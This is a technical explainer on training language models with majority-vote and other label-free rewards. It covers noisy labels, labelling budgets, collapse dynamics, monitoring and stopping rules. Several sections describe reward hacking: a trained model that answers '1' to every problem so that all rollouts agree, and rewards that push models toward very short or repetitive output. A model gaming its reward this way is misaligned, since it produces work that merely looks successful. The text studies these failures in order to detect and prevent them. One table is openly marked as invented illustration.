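Labels on easy problems may not help with hard ones, and a label changes nothing if the model already solves the problem every time. Labels in one subject may also fail to prevent self-confirmation in another. Yang and colleagues combined 1,000 labelled mathematics problems with 1,000 unlabelled problems from other fields. Training on plain majority votes for the unlabelled half gave an average accuracy of 45.8% on three general benchmarks, below the 48.9% reached without any labels. Using TraPO to select among the unlabelled problems raised the average to 56.9%.

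The labels can be wrong. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) separates wrong labels that the model's rollouts can reach from those they can't. If no rollout matches a wrong label, every solution earns 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. If some do, training reinforces them. If an annotator made the bracket slip, the label would reward seven of the ten solutions, and the error would persist for the whole run because the label never changes. Labels from a similar model are a poor substitute for expert answers because that model is likely to make the same mistakes as the one being trained.

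Experiments can understate this damage if some of the supposedly wrong labels are right. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore rechecks model-generated labels to make sure they are wrong, and concludes that wrong labels seriously harm training. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training with few labels, has a separate process that corrects doubtful labels during the run.

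Even a correct label can reward bad reasoning, as it would in the coffee-shop problem. A model that judges solutions can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested models on judging mathematical proofs, first by the verdict alone and then by whether they also located and explained the error as experts had. The average share of flawed proofs correctly rejected was 12.3 percentage points lower under the second test. A trainer who cares about the reasoning needs experts to read at least some solutions in full.

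### A budget for 10,000 problems

Suppose a trainer has 10,000 problems and the majority vote is right on 70% of them. Experts need six minutes per answer, so labelling everything would take 1,000 hours. With 100 hours, the trainer can buy 1,000 answers and might divide them like this:

| Use | Expert answers |
|---|---|
| Random problems kept out of training, to measure accuracy | 200 |
| Random problems for training the solver and the classifiers | 300 |
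| Problems where a correct answer probably loses the vote | 400 |
| Second opinions on labels that contradict a strong majority | 100 |

This leaves 9,800 problems for training, 700 of them with labels. If the classifiers work fairly well, perhaps 60% of the 400 targeted problems will have a wrong vote, compared with 30% of randomly chosen ones. Suppose also that the votes on the 3,000 problems rated most reliable are 90% correct. The trainer's options then compare as follows:

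| Plan | True labels | Votes used | Wrong votes | Share of training problems with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 random labels, all votes | 700 | 9,100 | 2,730 | 28% |
| 300 random and 400 targeted labels, all votes | 700 | 9,100 | 2,610 | 27% |
| The same labels, 3,000 most reliable votes | 700 | 3,000 | 300 | 8% |
| The same labels, no votes | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Targeting the labels removes only 120 more wrong votes than labelling at random, while dropping the doubtful votes removes 2,310. Targeted labels are still worth getting, because more of them go to problems where the solver has a correct answer to learn from. The trainer should also try the plan without votes, since adding unselected votes to true labels brought little or no benefit in both sets of experiments.

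The 90% figure is an assumption that the 200 problems kept out of training can test. About 66 of them should fall among those rated most reliable, which gives a margin of error of about seven points. If the votes on these are only 75% correct, the trainer should train on fewer problems.

The second opinions should catch many of the experts' isolated errors, because a wrong label on a problem the model usually solves will contradict a strong majority of its answers. They won't catch a label that repeats the model's own mistake, so rechecking a few labels that agree with the vote is also worthwhile.

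A recurring mistake may need its own labels. If the bracket slip is likely on 300 of the problems, the 300 random labels will cover only about nine of them. By the earlier calculation, at p = 0.4 the trainer would need labels on about 50 of the 300. With only nine, the trainer could keep fewer than 45 of the unlabelled ones in the training set. So when the first labels reveal a recurring mistake, the trainer should use some of the 400 targeted labels on similar problems and drop the votes on the rest until the model usually solves them.

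## Sizing, monitoring and stopping a training run

Training on majority votes usually works at first. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, continued such runs well past their best point. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 17,398 competition problems from DAPO, 12,000 problems from MATH, and 919 problems from older AIME papers. Each step used 16 problems, with 32 rollouts per problem. For comparison, they also trained on each set with the true answers.

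At its peak, training on votes roughly doubled the starting model's average accuracy on newer competition problems with every training set. Training on MATH or AIME votes matched training on the true answers. With DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level eventually reached by training on the true answers, then fell sharply. The MATH run also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

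The decline began about halfway through the first pass over DAPO, which takes about 1,090 steps, so repeated problems can't have caused it. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with the number 1, surrounded by random words. This earned the maximum reward because all 32 rollouts agreed. The reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped just as accuracy fell.

The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH. But *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines on MATH for three other Qwen models, so whether training on a given problem set stays stable may depend on the setup.

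### Five rewards, three kinds of failure

He and colleagues, in their study of how far label-free training can scale, tested whether a different self-generated reward would avoid the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards:

| Reward | What it favours | How the run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most frequent final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Slow decline |
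| Probability | A high product of all token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token solution earns a probability reward of 0.36 and a 10-token solution earns 0.60, so the model learns to write less. Rewarding low average entropy can instead teach it to write more. If a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 100 repeated tokens with almost no entropy roughly halves the average.

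At first, training with majority-vote answers matched or exceeded training with true answers. He and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Combining the most stable choices postponed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They suspect a fundamental limit, which is plausible, but they tuned only one small model on one collection of problems.

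Step counts from different papers are not directly comparable. In the runs of Shafayat and colleagues, 500 steps meant 8,000 visits to problems, while the 1,000 steps here meant about 68,000. Anyone using these figures to plan a run should convert them to visits.

### Why small sets stay stable

He and colleagues also trained the same model on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training stayed stable on the sets of 32 and 128 problems but collapsed on all sets of 512 or more. Three repeats of the smaller sizes gave the same result. For this model and number of steps, the size limit for stable training is therefore between 128 and 512 problems. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable, and it improved accuracy on AIME 2024 as well.

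Training on fewer problems changed the model less. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. He et al. think that a small set leads the model to memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour.

Shafayat and colleagues add that small training sets run out of signal. When they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the votes soon became almost unanimous and the updates nearly stopped. A large set keeps providing problems on which the model's answers still vary, and the model can easily raise agreement on all of them by always giving the same answer.

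### A race between separate and shared changes

Ding turns this idea into a formula for the critical number of problems. In the model, each problem i has two possible answers, + and −, and the policy gives + with log-odds

z_i = u_i + λv

Here u_i affects only problem i, while v affects every problem. In a language model, v might be a preference for small whole numbers or for a certain format. The coupling λ measures how strongly v affects each problem's answer.

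The average push towards the leading answer is the same as for a single problem with three votes, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is that answer's probability. With N problems, training visits each one once in N draws, so u_i changes at a rate proportional to F/N. But every problem pushes v, so its effect on the answers doesn't slow as N grows.

Suppose the model leans towards + on half the problems and towards − on the other half, all equally strongly, so their pushes on v cancel. If sampling noise then shifts v slightly towards +, the model becomes more confident on the problems where it leans towards + and less confident on the rest. Until p reaches about 0.79, where F has its maximum, greater confidence means a stronger push, so the + side pushes harder and the shift grows. Beyond that point, greater confidence weakens the push and the shift fades.

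The outcome depends on how large the shift becomes before the problems settle on their own answers. More problems make each one settle more slowly, which gives the shift more time. Dividing the two rates of change shows that it grows by a factor of [F\*/F(a)] raised to the power λ²N. If it starts at size δ, it becomes large enough to flip the opposing problems at about

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F(a)])

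The symbols mean the following:

- N_c is the critical number of problems, above which all of them end with the same answer.
- δ is the starting size of the shared shift, which comes from sampling noise.
- λ is the coupling between the shared parameter and each problem.
- a is the initial confidence, which is the log-odds of each problem's preferred answer at the start.
- F(a) is the push at that confidence, and F\* is its maximum, about 0.096.

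With δ = 0.01, the formula gives these critical sizes:

| Initial confidence a | Probability of preferred answer | N_c at λ = 0.1 | N_c at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 900 | 220 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Above 1.32 | Above 0.79 | No collapse | No collapse |

In this model, confidence is unrelated to correctness. In Ding's simulations, the initial majority was right on 80% of the problems. Above the critical training-set size, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance with two answers. Below that size, accuracy stayed near 80% because the wrong majority answer prevailed on the other 20% of problems. A small training set can therefore prevent a collapse to one answer without correcting wrong majority answers.

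### Tests of the theory

Simulations with real sampling noise matched the formula's general pattern but not its exact sizes. At λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, half the runs collapsed at 536 problems, whereas the formula gives 900. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical size from 5,750 to 60, a slightly larger drop than the formula predicts for a fixed δ. Increasing the batch size sixteenfold only about doubled the critical size. With GRPO, using 16 votes per problem instead of three raised it from 548 to 1,557. Populations that started above the confidence limit never collapsed, even in runs ten times as long.

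Ding then trained small Transformers to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. After a brief stage with labels, 924 runs continued training on majority votes alone. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six collapsed with 512 or more.

A second version of the network had to reverse its answer when the two groups changed places, so no change in the weights could push all answers the same way. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias to this version, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. In this small network, at least, pushing all answers the same way caused the collapse.

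Predicting which networks would collapse was much harder. Ding measured the couplings before training and used them to simulate each run. The predictions matched the majority outcome in 71% of the settings, while always predicting collapse would have matched in 73%. They ranked the runs fairly well by risk but underestimated it, with an average predicted risk of 46% against an actual collapse rate of 71%. One network with almost no predicted growth in the shared push collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The predictions fail partly because training changes the couplings. A high predicted risk is still a useful warning, but runs with a low predicted risk can also collapse.

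Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, and nobody has measured λ for the model that He and colleagues used. The theory explains why their larger sets collapsed, but it can't yet predict where the limit falls between 128 and 512.

Wilson and colleagues offer some evidence that update errors partly share a direction in real language models. During a majority-vote run of Qwen3-4B-Base, they measured how each update differed from the one that true labels would have produced. These errors, taken from nine steps, had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for updates from true labels. The shared component was small, but it made the errors add up slightly faster than independent errors would.

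### Choosing the size and the labels

A trainer who wants to improve a model on one narrow set of problems can reasonably use 128 problems or fewer. Larger sets need more protection against collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, selected by true accuracy in one version and by vote share in another. Neither version collapsed in three passes, and both did about as well as training with true answers on all of DAPO.

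This fits Ding's theory, in which problems that the model is already confident about are less affected by the shared push. But the reward soon levelled off at around 0.9, so the model had little left to learn, and Shafayat and colleagues expect that a longer run could still collapse. Like any vote threshold, selection by vote share also keeps problems where a large majority of the model's answers agree on the same wrong answer.

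Another option is to collect the votes once, from the original model, and train on those stored answers. The model can then no longer earn the full reward by always answering 1. Shafayat and colleagues found this more stable than updating the votes and about as accurate. But accuracy fell to zero in He and colleagues' run with stored votes, and Wilson and colleagues found that stored votes gave much less of the useful update than current ones. Stored votes are worth trying, but they need the same monitoring.

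### When correct answers disappear

A model can lose the correct answers to many problems before its overall accuracy falls. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked every problem in majority-vote runs of three models. Their warning signal, which requires no labels, is the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer has changed since the previous step.

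The flip rate typically rose early, while the votes were split among several answers, and then dropped as the votes settled. Any fall in accuracy became visible only afterwards. Lin and colleagues looked at the MATH-500 problems on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up worse or never became reliable. The correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems at the start and almost none in the last third of training. Some of that decline comes from choosing the problems by how they ended, so its timing is more informative than its size.

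A falling flip rate shows that the rollouts are converging on one answer, but not whether that answer is correct. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and each majority vote uses three rollouts. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4, two independent majority votes disagree 46% of the time. If its probability is either 0.1 or 0.9, they disagree only 5% of the time.

Average accuracy can hide these losses. On MATH-500, the Llama model's average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but 53.8% of the problems were classed as "degraded" and only 0.2% as "learned". These figures exaggerate the imbalance, because "degraded" covers drops in accuracy, while "learned" covers only problems that went from unsolvable to solvable. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, only 0.8% of the problems degraded.

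Lin and colleagues use these signals in a method called TTRL-Guard. It makes weaker updates while a problem's majority answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to losing answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips some updates once a contested problem has settled. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. But in the bracket example, the correct answer has only two votes in ten, too few to earn the small reward.

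The flip rate is most useful for deciding when to act. A trainer can save a checkpoint while the rate is near its peak and check labelled problems more often as it falls. Any remaining labels may help most on problems whose majority answer is still changing. The paper defines "match rate" both as the share of problems with a correct majority, which requires labels, and as the majority's share of the votes, which doesn't.

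### What to measure during a run

Training reward measures progress poorly. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a model trained entirely on wrong labels received an average reward 149% higher than one trained on clean labels, while its reasoning became shorter and less accurate. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted up to 90% of the labels for a Llama model. The reward curves hardly changed, but test accuracy fell once half the labels were wrong.

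However, a reward that levels off very early is a warning sign. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with true answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach 99% of its maximum reward, by which point it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. They conclude that models that reach their maximum reward quickly tend to memorise.

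Five other measurements give a better picture:

- Measure accuracy on labelled problems kept out of training, both for single rollouts and for the majority answer. In the majority-vote run of Wilson and colleagues, single-rollout accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 points, almost as much as the 26.2 points with true labels. Majority accuracy rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9.
- Measure agreement, the average share of rollouts that give the majority answer, on the same problems. Agreement should rise in any successful run, so the warning sign is a growing gap between agreement and accuracy.
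- Count how many different answers the model gives to each problem, and how often it gives the same answer to different problems. The second count would have exposed the model that always answered 1.
- If there is a verifier, have it judge a fixed set of solutions known to be wrong, so that any change in its approval rate comes from the verifier. Include some correct solutions to detect a verifier that rejects everything, and add recent mistakes from the solver as a separate set.
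- Track response length and the share of rollouts with a readable final answer. Length exposes both very short answers and repetition. In the run of Wilson and colleagues, the readable share fell from 84% to 75% between steps 8 and 20.

The following numbers are invented. They show how two runs that start from the same model might differ:

| Measurement (invented) | Start | Healthy, step 200 | Healthy, step 400 | Self-confirming, step 200 | Self-confirming, step 400 |
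|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-rollout accuracy | 40% | 52% | 57% | 47% | 38% |
| Majority accuracy | 52% | 60% | 65% | 54% | 40% |
| Agreement | 55% | 68% | 74% | 75% | 93% |
| Agreement minus single-rollout accuracy | 15 | 16 | 17 | 28 | 55 |
| Different answers per problem, out of 16 rollouts | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Problems with the most common answer overall | 3% | 3% | 3% | 5% | 21% |
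| Known wrong solutions approved | 30% | 27% | 24% | 41% | 68% |
| Median response length, in tokens | 620 | 680 | 700 | 540 | 310 |

The self-confirming run has obviously failed by step 400, but signs of failure are visible at step 200. At that point, the gap between agreement and accuracy has nearly doubled, majority accuracy has barely changed, and the verifier approves more wrong solutions. Single-rollout accuracy has also risen seven points, so the run could be mistaken for a success.

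Varied answers don't prove that a run is healthy. Ding added a bonus for using both answers equally often across the training problems. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 runs collapsed to one answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network followed an arbitrary rule. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama models kept more varied outputs than Qwen models but generalised less well. A better sign was whether the written steps supported the final answer, so someone should read a few solutions at each check.

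The model's uncertainty about individual tokens is even harder to interpret. In He and colleagues' runs, it fell faster when the model trained on voted answers than when it trained on true answers. But it rose sharply late in Wilson and colleagues' run, and Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote almost random words before its fixed answer.

### When to stop

A small labelled set is enough to detect a large decline. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped training where accuracy on them peaked. At that point, accuracy on all their other test sets was close to its best.

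If a trainer tests each checkpoint on the same 200 problems and the change in accuracy per problem has a standard deviation of 30 points, the average change has a margin of error of about four points. A reasonable rule is to stop when accuracy has been more than four points below its best at two checks in a row, and return to the best checkpoint. If the gap between agreement and accuracy grows by ten points, or the verifier approves clearly more wrong solutions, the trainer should pause and investigate even if accuracy is still rising. These limits are starting points, which the trainer can adjust after a short trial run shows how much each measurement normally varies.

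Checks should be frequent at first, perhaps every ten steps, because some base models collapse within 40 steps. The trainer should also report final accuracy on labelled problems that were not used to choose the checkpoint, because the best of many checkpoints will score slightly too high on the problems used to choose it.

### Steps to collapse as a test of a base model

He et al. compare base models by how long they take to collapse. They train each model on majority votes and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. A model that collapses later should gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers, because its most confident answers are more often right.

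Seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families lasted between 14 and 195 steps before collapsing, with settings chosen to speed up the collapse. Those that lasted longer also gained more on AIME 2024 from training with true answers. The number of steps predicted these gains better than the difference between a model's accuracy on one attempt and its success rate over 256 attempts. The whole test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models with true answers.

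A model's earlier training matters as well as its family. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while a version of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept its reward accuracy above 80%. In the Llama family, a base model failed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version improved before also collapsing.

This is a promising way to choose between candidates, but seven models is a small sample. He et al. also describe the test as label-free, although measuring reward accuracy requires an answer key. Without an answer key, one would need a substitute measure, such as the step at which the model gives the same answer to most problems, and nobody has shown that this would rank models equally well.

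### Why a gain alone proves little

Even random rewards can raise a model's score. *Checking the Checkers* discusses an experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewards based on the true answers raised it by 29.1. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so most of the 29.1-point gain didn't depend on the rewards being right. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

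Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains mainly to benchmark problems in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards brought consistent gains.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a similar split between model families. Rewarding incorrect answers raised the scores of Qwen3-8B but not those of a Llama and an OLMo model, although Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of memorisation than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Other explanations involve clipping, which limits the size of GRPO's updates. Clipping may strengthen Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in code or, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues, mainly change how varied the outputs are. *Checking the Checkers*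 treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

A trainer doesn't need to settle this debate to find out whether majority votes helped. The following runs, with the same model, problems and number of steps, separate the main explanations:

| Comparison run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Random rewards, given to the same share of rollouts | Whether the gain depends on the votes at all |
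| A reward for any readable final answer | Whether the model mainly learned the format |
| True answers, with the problems in the same order | How much accuracy the votes lose |
| Votes stored before training | Whether updating the votes helps |
| Majority votes with a model from another family | Whether the gain depends on one family's earlier training |

All of these runs should use test problems published after the model's training data was collected, and the same prompt before and after training. If the budget allows only one comparison, random rewards are the best choice for a Qwen model, because they need no labels and have produced large gains. Each run needs at least two or three seeds, because in Wilson and colleagues' experiments the advantage of true labels over votes at step 10 was smaller than the difference between seeds.
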